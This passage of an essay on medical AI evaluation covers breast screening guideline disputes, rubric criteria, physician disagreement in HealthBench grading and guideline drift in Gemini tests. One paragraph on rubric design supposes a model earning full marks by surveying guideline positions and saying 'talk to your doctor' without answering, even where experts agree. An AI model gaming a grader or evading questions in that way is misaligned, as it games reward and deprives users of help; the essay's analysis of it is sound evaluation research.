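ACP drew on the same systematic reviews as the task force, along with Canadian and European guidelines, and kept 50 as the starting age for routine screening. ACP's guidance, *Screening for Breast Cancer in Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Adult Females* (2026), advises doctors to discuss risk, preferences and the uncertain benefits with women in their forties, and to start screening those who want it. The harms it lists include distress from false positives, unnecessary treatment and radiation. A Medscape report on the guidance, which includes comments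 from ACP's Amir Qaseem, gives the chance of at least one false positive over ten years of annual mammograms as 50 to 60 percent.

ACR and the Society of Breast Imaging immediately objected in a joint statement, quoted by HealthDay (2026). They called the guidance's information "outdated and hyperbolic" and warned that the guidance might contribute to thousands more deaths a year. ACR added in a release carried by KOTA Radio that nearly all women who have had a false positive still endorse regular screening. That is relevant evidence about how women weigh the harms, but a woman can endorse regular screening without wanting it every year from age 40.

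The bodies also disagree about whose guidelines count as evidence. Carolyn Crandall of ACP told Healio that ACP left the ACS and ACR guidelines out of its review because they did not meet its criteria. One criterion excluded guidelines more than five years old, which explains why ACP omitted the ACS's 2015 guideline but not why it omitted the ACR's 2023 update.

Recommendations also have different practical consequences. The task force doesn't consider cost, but its 2024 grade for screening from 40 triggered wider insurance coverage in the United States. A public programme has to find the staff and machines. Manitoba, Canada, announced in December 2026 that it would lower its screening age to 40 at the end of that month. Elizabeth Glaseman, a breast cancer survivor who welcomed the decision, told Gerrard (2026), in *Breast cancer screening age drops to 40*, that the change doesn't mean the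 province has the machines, professionals or space for it.

### What the models estimate

*Collaborative Modeling to Compare Different Breast Cancer Screening Strategies* (Trentham-Dietz, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) describes the modeling behind the 2024 recommendation. Six research groups each simulated American women born in 1980, using shared data on how often cancer occurs, how well mammography finds it and how well treatment works. They followed the simulated women until death under 36 screening schedules and assumed every woman attended every appointment.

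A false positive here means a woman without cancer is called back for more images. An overdiagnosed cancer is one that would never have been found in her lifetime without screening, so treating it can only harm her. The figures below are lifetime totals per 1,000 women compared with no screening. They are based on tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds an image in slices, and all four schedules stop at age 74.

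| Schedule | Deaths averted | False positives | Overdiagnosed cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two years from 50 | 6.7 | 873 | 12 |
| Every two years from 40 | 8.2 | 1,376 | 14 |
| Every year from 45 to 54, then every two years | 8.2 | 1,317 | 20 |
| Every year from 40 | 10.3 | 2,096 | 21 |

The number of false positives can exceed 1,000 because one woman can have several. Each figure is the median of the models' results, so subtracting one row from another gives only an approximate difference. Trentham-Dietz and colleagues compared starting ages within each model and found that starting at 40 instead of 50 averted a median of 1.3 more deaths per 1,000 women, or one for about every 770. The earlier start also led to 503 more false positives, 65 more biopsies that found no cancer and two more overdiagnosed cancers. Life expectancy rose by an average of about 15 days per woman, though nearly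 all of that gain would go to the few whose deaths screening prevented.

The benefit is larger for Black women, who die of breast cancer more often than white women. In the models, starting at 40 averted 1.8 more deaths per 1,000 Black women. Screening them every year in their forties would narrow the gap in death rates, but the gap would remain large. A panel that gives extra weight to narrowing it has another reason to favor more screening.

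The models did not include the British schedule. Another modeling study, *Trade-Offs Between Harms and Benefits of Different Breast Cancer Screening Intervals*, supports screening every three years from age 50 to 74 for women at average or low risk whose breasts are not dense. For them, more frequent screening added harms but little benefit.

### How the weights choose the schedule

To rank the four schedules, someone has to decide how many false positives or overdiagnosed cancers are as bad as one death. Let *D*, *F* and *O* be the deaths averted, false positives and overdiagnosed cancers per 1,000 women. If *f* false positives are as bad as one death, and so are *o* overdiagnosed cancers, the net benefit is

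$$D - \frac{F}{f} - \frac{O}{o}$$

The guideline bodies don't publish weights like these, and the ones in the next table are invented. For example, with *f* at 1,000 and *o* at 4, screening every two years from age 40 is worth 8.2 − 1.4 − 3.5 = 3.3 deaths averted.

| Schedule | *f* = 1,000, *o* = 20 | *f* = 1,000, *o* = 4 | *f* = 300, *o* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two years from 50 | 5.2 | 2.8 | **0.8** |
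| Every two years from 40 | 6.1 | **3.3** | 0.1 |
| Every year from 45 to 54, then every two years | 5.9 | 1.9 | −1.2 |
| Every year from 40 | **7.2** | 3.0 | −1.9 |

Someone who thinks overdiagnosis is a fairly minor harm should prefer the radiologists' schedule. The task force's schedule is better for someone who thinks four overdiagnoses, each perhaps leading to unnecessary surgery and years of worry, are as bad as one death. Someone who also gives more weight to false alarms should prefer starting at 50, as ACP suggests by default. None of these weightings seems unreasonable.

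The third schedule, which resembles the cancer society's, isn't the best in any column. It averts as many deaths as screening every two years from 40 but overdiagnoses six more women. It would be best for someone who ignored overdiagnosis and considered a death about as bad as 330 false positives, a narrow range of values. The society wrote its advice nine years before these estimates appeared, so the result is a reason to review that advice but doesn't prove that the society misjudged the evidence it had.

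*Five-Year Absolute Risk–Based and Age-Based Breast Cancer Screening in the US*, a later modeling study, found that which schedules ranked as efficient also depended on the measure of benefit. Counting years of life gained instead of deaths prevented gives more weight to preventing a death at 45 than at 75.

### The WISDOM trial

A team led from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) tried to get past the argument about age by basing the screening schedule on each woman's own risk. *The WISDOM Study*, its 2017 design paper, subtitled "breaking the deadlock in the breast cancer screening debate", describes a plan to enroll 100,000 women and randomly assign about 65,000 of them. Only 28,372 agreed to random assignment, with 14,212 assigned to risk-based screening and 14,160 to annual mammograms. They were 40 to 74 years old, came from all 50 states and had never had breast cancer.

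For the risk-based group, the researchers estimated each woman's risk from tests of nine genes, a polygenic score (which adds up many small genetic effects), breast density and medical history. Women at the highest risk were to have a scan every six months, alternating between mammography and MRI. Those at elevated risk were to get a mammogram every year and advice on lowering their risk. Those at average risk were to get a mammogram every two years. Women in their forties with a five-year breast cancer risk below 1.3 percent were to delay screening until their risk reached that level or they turned 50.

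The trial mainly tested whether risk-based screening would let more cancers reach stage IIB or beyond, when a tumor is typically large or has spread to the lymph nodes. PcMED Project's *RCT Results* reports rates of 30.0 per 100,000 person-years with risk-based screening and 48.0 with annual screening over about five years. The difference was −18, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −40.2 to 4.1, according to epocrates, so risk-based screening was noninferior. But medwireNews' *Risk-based breast cancer screening noninferior to annual mammograms* reports that it did not reduce biopsies, which was the trial's other main aim.

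The headline of Thompson (2025), *Risk-Based Breast Cancer Screening Outperforms Annual Mammograms, Clinical Trial Finds*, overstates the trial's result. The confidence interval for the difference between groups includes zero, and the rates correspond to only about 22 advanced cancers in one group and 35 in the other.

AAFP reports 46,919 mammograms per 100,000 person-years in the trial's annual group and 43,084 in the risk-based group. The annual group's rate is less than one mammogram per woman every two years, so either many women skipped their yearly mammogram or the researchers missed some. Because the two groups received nearly the same amount of mammography by these figures, the trial is better evidence that doctors can safely redistribute screening according to risk than that women can safely have much less of it.

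Women seem to like risk-based screening. Among those who declined random assignment and chose for themselves, 89 percent picked it (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). But they had volunteered for a study of it, so they may have been keener on it than most women.

Laura Esserman, who led the trial, said in a statement from UCSF (2025) that the findings "should transform clinical guidelines". By December 2026 none of the five bodies in the table had adopted the trial's schedule. ACP published its new guidance four months after the results and still set its schedule by age. ACR's *Mammography Saves Lives* still recommends a risk discussion by age 25 and yearly mammograms from age 40. Some of this is ordinary delay, but the trial also did not test the questions that most divide the bodies, because it had no group in which every woman was screened every two years and none in which every woman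 waited until 50.

### What a trial could and could not settle

Both sides of the peanut debate wanted fewer allergic children, so LEAP could largely settle it by measuring which diet achieved that. The beta-blocker dispute is mostly similar, although cardiologists also disagree about who bears the burden of proof.

Suppose a perfect trial of mammography confirmed the models' estimates exactly, with 1.3 more deaths averted and 503 more false positives from starting at 40. ACR and ACP could both accept these numbers, and ACR could still recommend starting at 40 while ACP left the choice to the woman. The trial would measure the effects of each schedule, but it would not determine how many false positives are acceptable for each death averted.

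But the dispute is also about facts. For screening every two years from 40, the models' estimates of overdiagnosis range from 4 to 37 cancers per 1,000 women. If four such cases are as bad as one death, the harm equals that of one to more than nine deaths. Even with the weights fixed at the middle column of the table, starting at 40 yields a net gain of 2.7 deaths averted per 1,000 women in the Georgetown and Albert Einstein model, but a net loss of 0.6 in the Wisconsin and Harvard model. Better data could settle that difference, and might lead some people to prefer a different schedule without changing their values.

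The distinction matters for grading because the patient sometimes has the missing information. Only a woman considering a mammogram can say how much a false alarm would trouble her, whereas a mother can't tell a doctor whether introducing peanut early prevents allergy.

### One question and three criteria

Suppose a woman writes: "I'm 42 and at average risk. Should I be having mammograms, and how often?" Here are three defensible answers, each with a short reason:

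- Start now and go every two years, which captures much of the benefit with fewer false alarms than yearly screening.
- Start now and go every year, because that prevents the most deaths.
- Wait until 50, because the benefit before then is small and false alarms are common.

A rubric author could write the criterion in at least three ways, each worth 8 points. A single-schedule criterion might read "Recommends a mammogram every two years, starting at 40." An any-schedule criterion would accept whatever any of the five bodies recommends or allows for a woman of 42. A disagreement criterion would require the answer to say that the bodies differ and explain why. The table adds two more answers for comparison.

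| Answer | Single schedule | Any listed schedule | Explains the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, every two years | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Start now, every year | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Wait until 50 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Explains the disagreement and recommends nothing | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Explains the disagreement and recommends waiting | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The single-schedule criterion is easy to grade and rewards answers that follow the task force. It is clearly a convention criterion, because a rubric writer who preferred the radiologists' schedule could write an equally well supported criterion that reversed the scores of the first two answers.

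The any-schedule criterion treats all three answers fairly, but it awards points regardless of the reasoning, so "Go every year, or you will probably die of breast cancer" would also earn 8 points. Drawing up the list also requires judgment, as ACP's exclusion of two of the other bodies shows. The list would also leave out a good answer that no body has adopted. A model that advised the woman to have a WISDOM-style risk assessment before choosing a schedule would get no points, even though a randomized trial supports that advice. Separate rubrics for each country would shorten the list, and a panel could vote on how much credit each schedule deserves, but American bodies would still disagree with one another.

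The disagreement criterion gives no points to any of the three defensible answers, yet a model could earn full marks without answering her question by describing the guideline bodies' positions and adding "talk to your doctor". A developer who rewarded such responses would get more of them. The model could also start doing this on questions where informed experts agree, such as whether to give beta-blockers to a man with an ejection fraction of 35 percent, and a survey of opinions would only obscure the right answer.

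But an answer can be useful without recommending a single schedule. It might tell the woman that yearly mammograms suit someone who wants the lowest chance of dying of breast cancer and can tolerate false alarms, that every two years is a compromise, and that waiting suits someone who would find false alarms hard to bear. She can act on that because she knows which description fits her. A rubric should distinguish this answer from one that only reports that the guidelines disagree.

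The author could split the 8 points, giving 5 for recommending a listed schedule or stating which schedule fits which priority, and 3 for mentioning that guideline bodies differ and why. The conditional answer then earns 8, each of the three short answers earns 5, and the answer that recommends nothing earns 3. The author could also add a clause accepting a risk assessment as a sound first step. If the woman had written that she slept badly for months after a false alarm last year, the author should tighten the 5-point line to require a recommendation that takes this into account, since she has already given much of the information the model would otherwise need from her.

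## Physicians who disagree about the same HealthBench answer

When OpenAI tested the HealthBench grader, it had physicians mark the same answers against the same criteria, and they often gave different marks. Such disagreements between individual physicians are harder for a rubric author to find than the disagreements about mammograms that guideline bodies publish, because a finished rubric contains only the criteria someone chose to write.

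### How OpenAI tested the grader

To test whether GPT-4.1 could stand in for a physician in deciding whether an answer meets a criterion, OpenAI collected 60,896 such judgments from 186 of its 262 physicians. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each a combination of one conversation, one answer and one criterion. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building clinical language models, reports that two to five physicians judged each case.

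The test covered only 34 of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria. These consensus criteria, as OpenAI calls them, concern broad behaviors such as referring emergencies, asking for missing context and hedging. Inspect Evals describes them as having "strong physician agreement". As Kaul and Khurshid point out, physicians agreed on whether a criterion was relevant to a conversation, not on whether a particular answer met it.

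OpenAI scored the grader by macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that physicians agreed with and the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader also gave. Physicians marked 77 percent of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77 percent of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

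GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. *MeditronFO* reports 0.672 for the physicians themselves, with each one scored against the others who judged the same case. So GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, or slightly better.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because a grader can outscore physicians on this test by always giving the usual verdict, even when an unusual one is right. Suppose each physician independently departs from the usual verdict in 13 percent of cases. Two physicians would then agree about 77 percent of the time, which is close to the real figure, while a grader that always gave the usual verdict would agree with each of them 87 percent of the time.

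### What the variance shares mean

Borgohain and Mariathas used the same judgments to study the physicians instead of the grader. Physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. For comparison, two people who each independently marked a random 77 percent of criteria as met would disagree in about 35 percent of cases.

They counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, then estimated how much of the variance in the marks came from each source.

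| Source | Share of variance | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are more lenient than others on everything |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Answers meet some criteria more often than others |
| Remainder | 81.8% | Whatever is particular to the case |

The physician's share corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a physician one standard deviation more lenient than average marks about 7 percentage points more criteria as met. Differences in strictness explain little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 points.

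The criterion's share of the variance shows that some criteria are harder to meet than others, but not that physicians disagree about them more. In a separate analysis of disagreement, the choice of criterion explained only 3.6 to 6.9 percent of the variance.

The remaining 81.8 percent includes both disagreement between physicians and ordinary differences between good and bad answers, on which both physicians may have agreed. Borgohain and Mariathas's model can't separate the two because it has no term for the answer. They describe the remainder as noise in physicians' judgment, partly from how each physician reacts to particular cases and partly from chance on the day.

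A rough calculation separates disagreement between physicians from differences between answers. The variance from disagreement is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. Disagreement about the same case therefore accounts for about 60 percent of the variance, including the 2.4 percent that comes from leniency. More than 20 of the 81.8 percentage points come from differences between answers.

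That still leaves a great deal of disagreement that depends on the particular physician and case. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, gives the example of a patient with long-standing diabetes who reported dizziness, palpitations and a blood pressure of 160/98. Many of the disputed criteria required specific instructions, such as when to seek emergency care. One answer gave broadly correct advice, and the physicians disagreed about whether that was enough to meet a specific criterion. Physicians can disagree about this even when they fully agree on how to treat the patient.

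Borgohain and Mariathas had little success predicting which cases would divide physicians. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed. A model that used features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and one that used the meaning of the text scored 0.485.

### Missing information and uncertain medicine

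If physicians disagreed because the medicine is disputed, they should disagree most where it is uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas could test this on 8,526 cases because physicians had separately classified the kind of uncertainty in each conversation.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only the medicine itself is uncertain | 2,376 | 13.4% |
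| Information is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians were about as likely to disagree in cases where the medicine was uncertain as in cases without uncertainty. The odds ratio was 1.01, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.25. At the top of that interval, the disagreement rate would be about 16 percent, so the data are consistent with a modest effect but not a large one.

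Missing information multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. If it caused the extra disagreement, supplying the information would have lowered the disagreement rate across all 8,526 cases from about 19 to 13 percent. However, OpenAI may have applied different criteria to conversations with missing information, such as whether the answer asked for it, and those criteria may be harder to judge. The kind of uncertainty also explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

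Borgohain and Mariathas take the result as evidence that clinical ambiguity isn't the main cause of the disagreement, which seems right for these cases. Much of the disagreement seems to be about incomplete questions and how literally to read a criterion. So the fact that physicians disagree in more than a fifth of cases doesn't mean that about a fifth of HealthBench's criteria exclude valid answers.

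### Why medical disputes could still be common

OpenAI tested only criteria that physicians had agreed were relevant, which limits what the result can show about medical disputes. That selection might have excluded a criterion such as "Recommends a beta-blocker", and without such criteria, physicians would have few chances to disagree about treatment.

In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine and kept the detailed criteria written for each conversation. Pairs of physicians then marked one answer per conversation. They disagreed on 24.4 percent of 911 criteria, close to the 22.5 percent in OpenAI's test. If selecting agreed criteria had hidden a great deal of disagreement in OpenAI's test, the Japanese rate should have been much higher. The comparison is rough, because the Japanese physicians were also reviewing the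 criteria at the time and all the conversations were with patients or other laypeople.

The larger problem is that OpenAI asked the physicians to judge only whether an answer met a criterion, as the automated grader does, and not whether the criterion was fair. One cardiologist might give the 62-year-old man with an ejection fraction of 58 percent a beta-blocker, and another might not. If an answer advised against the drug, both would mark the criterion "Recommends a beta-blocker" as "not met". They would agree on the mark despite disagreeing about the treatment, and the answer would lose points for advice that one of them would have given.

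Vague questions and criteria are therefore easy to detect in these data, but a medical dispute can go undetected. The comparison of 13.2 and 13.4 percent would look much the same whether contested treatments were rare or common in HealthBench.

Disputes may be easier to find by comparing the criteria with one another, since graders could apply two contradictory criteria without ever disagreeing. Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench rubric that gave 7 points for stopping a medication and deducted 10 for the same thing. An answer that stopped the drug would lose 3 points overall, while one that continued it would neither gain nor lose any. They attribute such contradictions to several physicians writing criteria that nobody reconciled. One of the two physicians may have made a mistake, since Hisada and colleagues also found errors, including a deduction of 8 points for correct first aid.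 Two competent physicians who treat patients differently would likely write contradictory criteria too.

### Two graders and no majority

In 94.1 percent of the cases, exactly two physicians judged the answer. When they disagreed, one said "met" and the other said "not met", so there was no majority and no way to tell which of them held the unusual view.

A split between two physicians also doesn't show how divided the profession is. If 90 percent of physicians would mark a criterion as met, two picked at random will disagree 18 percent of the time. If opinion is evenly divided, they will disagree half the time, so a single split could come from either situation.

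Agreement between two physicians is also weak evidence of consensus. If 80 percent of physicians would say "met" and 20 percent "not met", two chosen at random will agree 68 percent of the time, and in 4 percent of cases both will hold the minority view. Some cases counted as agreement must therefore involve differences of opinion that a third or fourth grader would have revealed.

No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show whether a grade reflects a settled opinion or a lapse of attention. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time when the finding was atypia, a borderline abnormality. If physicians grading HealthBench were nearly as inconsistent, many of their disagreements would reflect no lasting difference of opinion.

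The marks also come without reasons, and people can give the same mark for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models and clinicians judged whether answers to patients left out something important. When both judged an answer incomplete, which a score based on verdicts alone would count as agreement, their reasons fully matched only 24.6 percent of the time. In one case, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could drop on the patient's abdomen, while the model's was a missing warning about conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy.

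### Agreement versus accuracy

Kaul and Khurshid examined the 5,105 cases in which two clinicians and GPT-4.1 judged whether the answer was factually accurate.

| | Both clinicians: accurate | Clinicians split | Both clinicians: inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1: accurate | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| GPT-4.1: inaccurate | 221 | 208 | 205 |

All three agreed in 3,380 cases, or 66.2 percent. Kaul and Khurshid assume the three were right in these cases and consider two possibilities for the rest.

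In the first scenario, GPT-4.1 is wrong whenever either clinician disagrees with it, so its accuracy is 66.2 percent. Both clinicians are right in the 467 cases where they jointly opposed GPT-4.1, and one of them is right in each of the 1,258 cases where they split, so their average accuracy is about 88 percent.

In the second scenario, GPT-4.1 is 100 percent accurate and the clinicians are 78.5 percent accurate. The table and every measure of agreement calculated from it are the same in both scenarios, but GPT-4.1 is more accurate than the clinicians only in the second. Neither scenario is realistic, but they show that a developer can't conclude from "clinician-level agreement" that a grader is as accurate as a clinician.

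Kaul and Khurshid call agreement "unmoored from the truth", which is too strong. The two clinicians disagreed in 24.6 percent of these cases, about the rate expected if each was right 86 percent of the time and their mistakes were independent. On those assumptions, they would be right about 97 percent of the time when they agreed, so their agreement would be excellent evidence.

Physicians don't make their mistakes independently, because they learn from the same textbooks, teachers and guidelines. Two American pediatricians in 2001 would probably both have rejected an answer that recommended peanut for a high-risk five-month-old. Agreement between graders works well for catching individual slips, such as a misread dose. It is least reliable where the standard of care itself is mistaken, since graders are most likely to share that error.

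The factual-accuracy cases also come closest to asking physicians about medicine itself, because a physician has to decide what is true to judge whether an answer is accurate. If medical disputes were a major source of disagreement, physicians should have split much more often on these cases than on the rest, but the rate was only about two points above the overall figure. This modestly supports Borgohain and Mariathas. However, a cardiologist might think an answer is unwise to advise withholding a beta-blocker, yet find no false statement in it.

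Developers can also raise agreement by training a grader to copy particular physicians. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) found that physicians grading five clinical tasks agreed with one another 67 to 95 percent of the time. On the hardest task to grade, they trained an open model on 93 graded answers to two cases, and its agreement with physicians rose from 46 to 61 percent. They suggest that researchers could train graders on different panels and see whether a study's conclusions change, which would help show how much a score depends on who did the grading. But a grader trained on one panel will also learn that panel's conventions, and its agreement score will improve whether or not those conventions are sound.

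### Endorsing a criterion

The physicians in OpenAI's test took the criteria as given. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) instead asked experts to check the criteria themselves in *PRBench*, a benchmark in law and finance. For its 1,100 tasks, 182 professionals produced 19,356 criteria. Experts who had not written the task then marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" with a short written reason, and they endorsed 93.9 percent of the criteria.

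Reviewers checked whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant to the task. A convention criterion can meet all three standards and still rule out a good answer, so the share of criteria open to dispute could exceed the roughly 6 percent maximum that this result suggests.

A task in *PRBench* shows how this can happen. A user asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock "without forced asset sales". One criterion gives 10 points for an answer that lists all four steps: timing and netting payments, borrowing against collateral the same day, upgrading the collateral, and rotating the portfolio or selling assets. A reviewer could reasonably endorse this criterion, since all four steps are recognized and relevant. But a treasurer might propose a sound plan that relies on only the first three, especially since the user hopes to avoid forced sales, and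 that plan would get none of the 10 points. The reviewer would probably not notice the problem unless someone showed them the plan.

In the Japanese study, the two reviewing physicians approved criteria at nearly the same rate, and they agreed in accepting 93.6 percent of them without changes. This agreement was hardly better than chance, because two people who each approve about 97 percent of the criteria will agree about 94 percent of the time even if they choose their objections at random. Hisada and colleagues therefore treat the figure as a sign of the criteria's quality, not as a measure of how reliably reviewers spot problems.

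Experts also find it easier to approve a criterion than to agree on how to apply it. When two of the experts in *PRBench* graded the same answers to 101 tasks, their agreement was 0.589 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement among the Japanese physicians was 0.51.

Asking experts a more demanding question wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), a study of machine-written medical rubrics, two experts judged whether rewarding each criterion would be "medically correct, safe, and non-misleading". A cardiologist could approve of rewarding an answer that prescribes a beta-blocker and still think it wrong to deduct points from one that doesn't.

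Reviewers would also need to be asked whether an informed colleague could defend an answer that fails the criterion, a question the guideline audit left open. The cardiologist could endorse the beta-blocker criterion and still answer yes. Answering this question takes longer than ticking "agree" because the reviewer has to think of alternatives, and reviewers who trained in the same place as the author will tend to miss the same alternatives the author missed. Including physicians who follow another country's guidelines and showing reviewers real answers that failed the criterion would help.

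Developers could estimate how common the problem is by reviewing a random sample of a benchmark's criteria. If reviewers found a defensible alternative for 30 of 300 sampled criteria, the share for the whole benchmark would probably lie between 7 and 14 percent. Neither the 22.5 percent disagreement rate nor the 93.9 percent endorsement rate can provide that estimate.

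## One answer, two editions of the same guidance

Even a carefully checked criterion can become outdated within a few months if the guidance behind it changes, and most rubrics are not updated. How much this matters depends on how fast guidance changes and how much it differs between countries. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, studied both for BMJ Best Practice, an online reference that summarizes guidelines and evidence for working doctors. Nearly all of the researchers work at Google, and they tested only Google's Gemini models.

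### From reference text to test case

BMJ Best Practice covers each condition in a long article called a monograph. Bergamaschi and colleagues used 354 American monographs and the International editions of 82 of the same topics. They chose those 82 because advice on them differs between regions. The International editions draw on British, European and other guidelines as well as American ones.

Gemini 3 Flash turned the treatment section of each monograph into a decision tree. For atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, one branch is an electric shock to restore the rhythm in an unstable patient, and another is drugs to slow the heart and prevent clots in a stable patient. Gemini also listed the alternative diagnoses, tests and complications in each monograph. Automated checks flagged any drug, dose or test that did not appear in the monograph, even if it was medically correct. This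 keeps invented medicine out of the records, but it also excludes any defensible treatment that BMJ's editors omitted.

For each branch or listed item, Gemini then wrote two to four fictional patient cases with a reference answer. For the main benchmark, Bergamaschi and colleagues sampled 3,200 of the 32,621 cases that passed further checks. No specialist reviewed the sampled cases one by one.

The grader, also a Gemini model, compares the whole answer with the reference and gives it one of four grades.

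| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4, adherent or acceptable | Matches the recommendation or makes another clinically appropriate choice |
| 3, minor deviation | Less than ideal but safe |
| 2, moderate deviation | A significant omission or poor choice, without immediate risk of severe harm |
| 1, major deviation | A contraindicated treatment, an unsafe dose or a missed emergency |

Adherence is the share of answers that get a 4. An answer can get this grade without following the recommendation, which in principle removes the main fault of a convention criterion. But the grader's instructions define acceptable departures narrowly. The grader can accept an equivalent drug from the same class, a valid alternative test or a suitable referral, and must not use outside clinical opinion to override the reference's explicit thresholds.

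The instructions specifically treat it as a minor deviation if an answer omits a beta-blocker highlighted in the reference and offers no equivalent. A well-argued answer that withheld the drug from the 62-year-old man with an ejection fraction of 58 percent would therefore probably get a 3 and count as non-adherent, while an answer that replaced metoprolol with bisoprolol would pass.

The grader gave the same grade as physicians on 178 of 200 AI-written plans. However, the physicians saw the reference answer and could confirm or correct an earlier automated grade, and the researchers tuned the grader on the same 200 plans. The agreement shows that the grader applies the reference much as physicians do, but the physicians did not have to judge whether the reference was too narrow.

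### How fast the reference moves

Between December 2025 and September 2026, BMJ revised 283 of the American topics. Gemini compared the editions, ignoring changes of wording and layout, and found that 140 of the 354 topics, about two in five, had changed in ways that would alter a doctor's decision.

The share of individual criteria that went out of date must be much smaller, because a whole topic counts as changed if even one dose is altered, and most of a monograph usually stays the same. BMJ also revises a topic when any of several underlying guidelines changes, so its topics change more often than a single society's guideline does. Still, a developer whose rubrics span hundreds of conditions should expect some criteria to go out of date within a year.

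Many guidelines rely on systematic reviews, whose conclusions also change. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) found 1,535 questions that Cochrane, a publisher of such reviews, had reviewed more than once between 2000 and early 2024. The conclusion had changed for a third of them (512), most often from "not enough information" to a definite answer. For example, a 2011 review of long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections called for larger trials, while the 2019 update concluded that the drugs may slightly reduce the risk of further infections. The one-third rate doesn't apply to all medical questions, because reviewers are more likely to return to a question when new studies have appeared.

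How a guideline revision affects an old rubric depends on the kind of change. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) present ChronoEvo, a benchmark of 1,709 changes between successive editions of guidelines. Nearly a third (541) added a recommendation. A rubric written before such a change gives no credit for the new advice but doesn't necessarily penalize it. Only 148 changes, or 9 percent, replaced or removed a recommendation, which can leave a rubric rewarding advice that the panel has dropped. Another 116 moved a threshold, which makes the old rubric wrong only for patients between the old and new values.

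### One patient between two thresholds

To test such changes, Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 630 cases in which the patient's treatment depends on which edition of the American guidance the doctor follows. In one, a 57-year-old man has stage 1 hypertension, the mildest grade (130–139 over 80–89). His estimated ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 8.4 percent.

Under the earlier guidance, doctors gave medication to such patients once their risk reached 10 percent. The 2025 American guideline lowered the threshold to 7.5 percent and introduced a new risk calculator. The change of calculator makes no difference for this man, because the old one puts his risk at 8.1 percent, also between the two thresholds.

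Suppose an answer recommends diet, exercise and a follow-up visit, but no drug yet. It passes under the old edition and fails under the new one. The grader would probably call it a moderate deviation, because that grade covers omitting a core first-line drug. An answer that started medication at once would get the opposite results.

A threshold like this combines evidence with a judgment about how much benefit justifies treatment. If we assume for illustration that a drug would cut the man's risk by a quarter, from 8.4 to 6.3 percent, doctors would have to treat about 48 men like him for ten years to spare one of them a heart attack, stroke or similar event. He might reasonably prefer to try diet and exercise for a few months first. But each reference answer in these cases names both the action the edition requires and the alternative the doctor must avoid, so the grader has little room to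 accept another clinically appropriate answer.

The 731 regional cases work in a similar way. Each describes a patient twice, once in the United States and once elsewhere, with a reference answer for each place. One patient is a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 4.5 percent. The American edition recommends a statin for nearly everyone with diabetes aged 40 to 75. The International edition follows British guidance, which recommends offering one routinely at a risk of 10 percent or higher. The answer "no statin for now" therefore fails under the American edition but passes under the International one.

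These two cases need different fixes. The American hypertension panel replaced its own advice, so a rubric for current practice should normally use the new threshold. But neither statin recommendation has replaced the other, so updating a rubric that includes only the American one won't stop it from penalizing a sound British answer.

### Supplying the right edition and the wrong one

Bergamaschi and colleagues tested seven Gemini models on these cases, with and without help. The table gives the average share of adherent answers. They reported some of these figures as gains or gaps, and the remaining values are calculated from those by addition or subtraction.

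| Cases | No help | Web search | Current or matching edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated American advice | 70.9% | 75.5% | 85.9% |
| Regional cases, American version | 69.2% | 68.8% | 82.4% |
| Regional cases, International version | 58.1% | 62.3% | 77.0% |

Without help, the models scored 11.1 percentage points higher on the American versions than on the International ones. They sometimes adopted local vocabulary, such as the British emergency number, while still applying American thresholds. Bergamaschi and colleagues suggest this is because most medical text in the training data is American. Giving the models the matching edition cut the gap to 5.4 points. Web search helped less, partly because it can bring up American or outdated pages.

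When the researchers supplied the outdated edition instead, every model scored lower than it had with no help. The wrong regional edition also sharply reduced scores on both versions of the regional cases. So the models follow the text they receive. This is useful to a hospital that wants local practice, but an outdated document can make answers worse than no document would.

The drop also shows that adherence measures agreement with a particular edition of the guidance. A model can read and apply last year's edition correctly and still produce a plan that fails this year. In the main benchmark, the newest model's adherence rose from 83.1 to 96.2 percent when it received only the relevant extract from the monograph. The extract made the model better at agreeing with BMJ Best Practice. That will usually help patients, but the score can't identify the cases where it doesn't.

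### Why doctors reached only 50.5 percent

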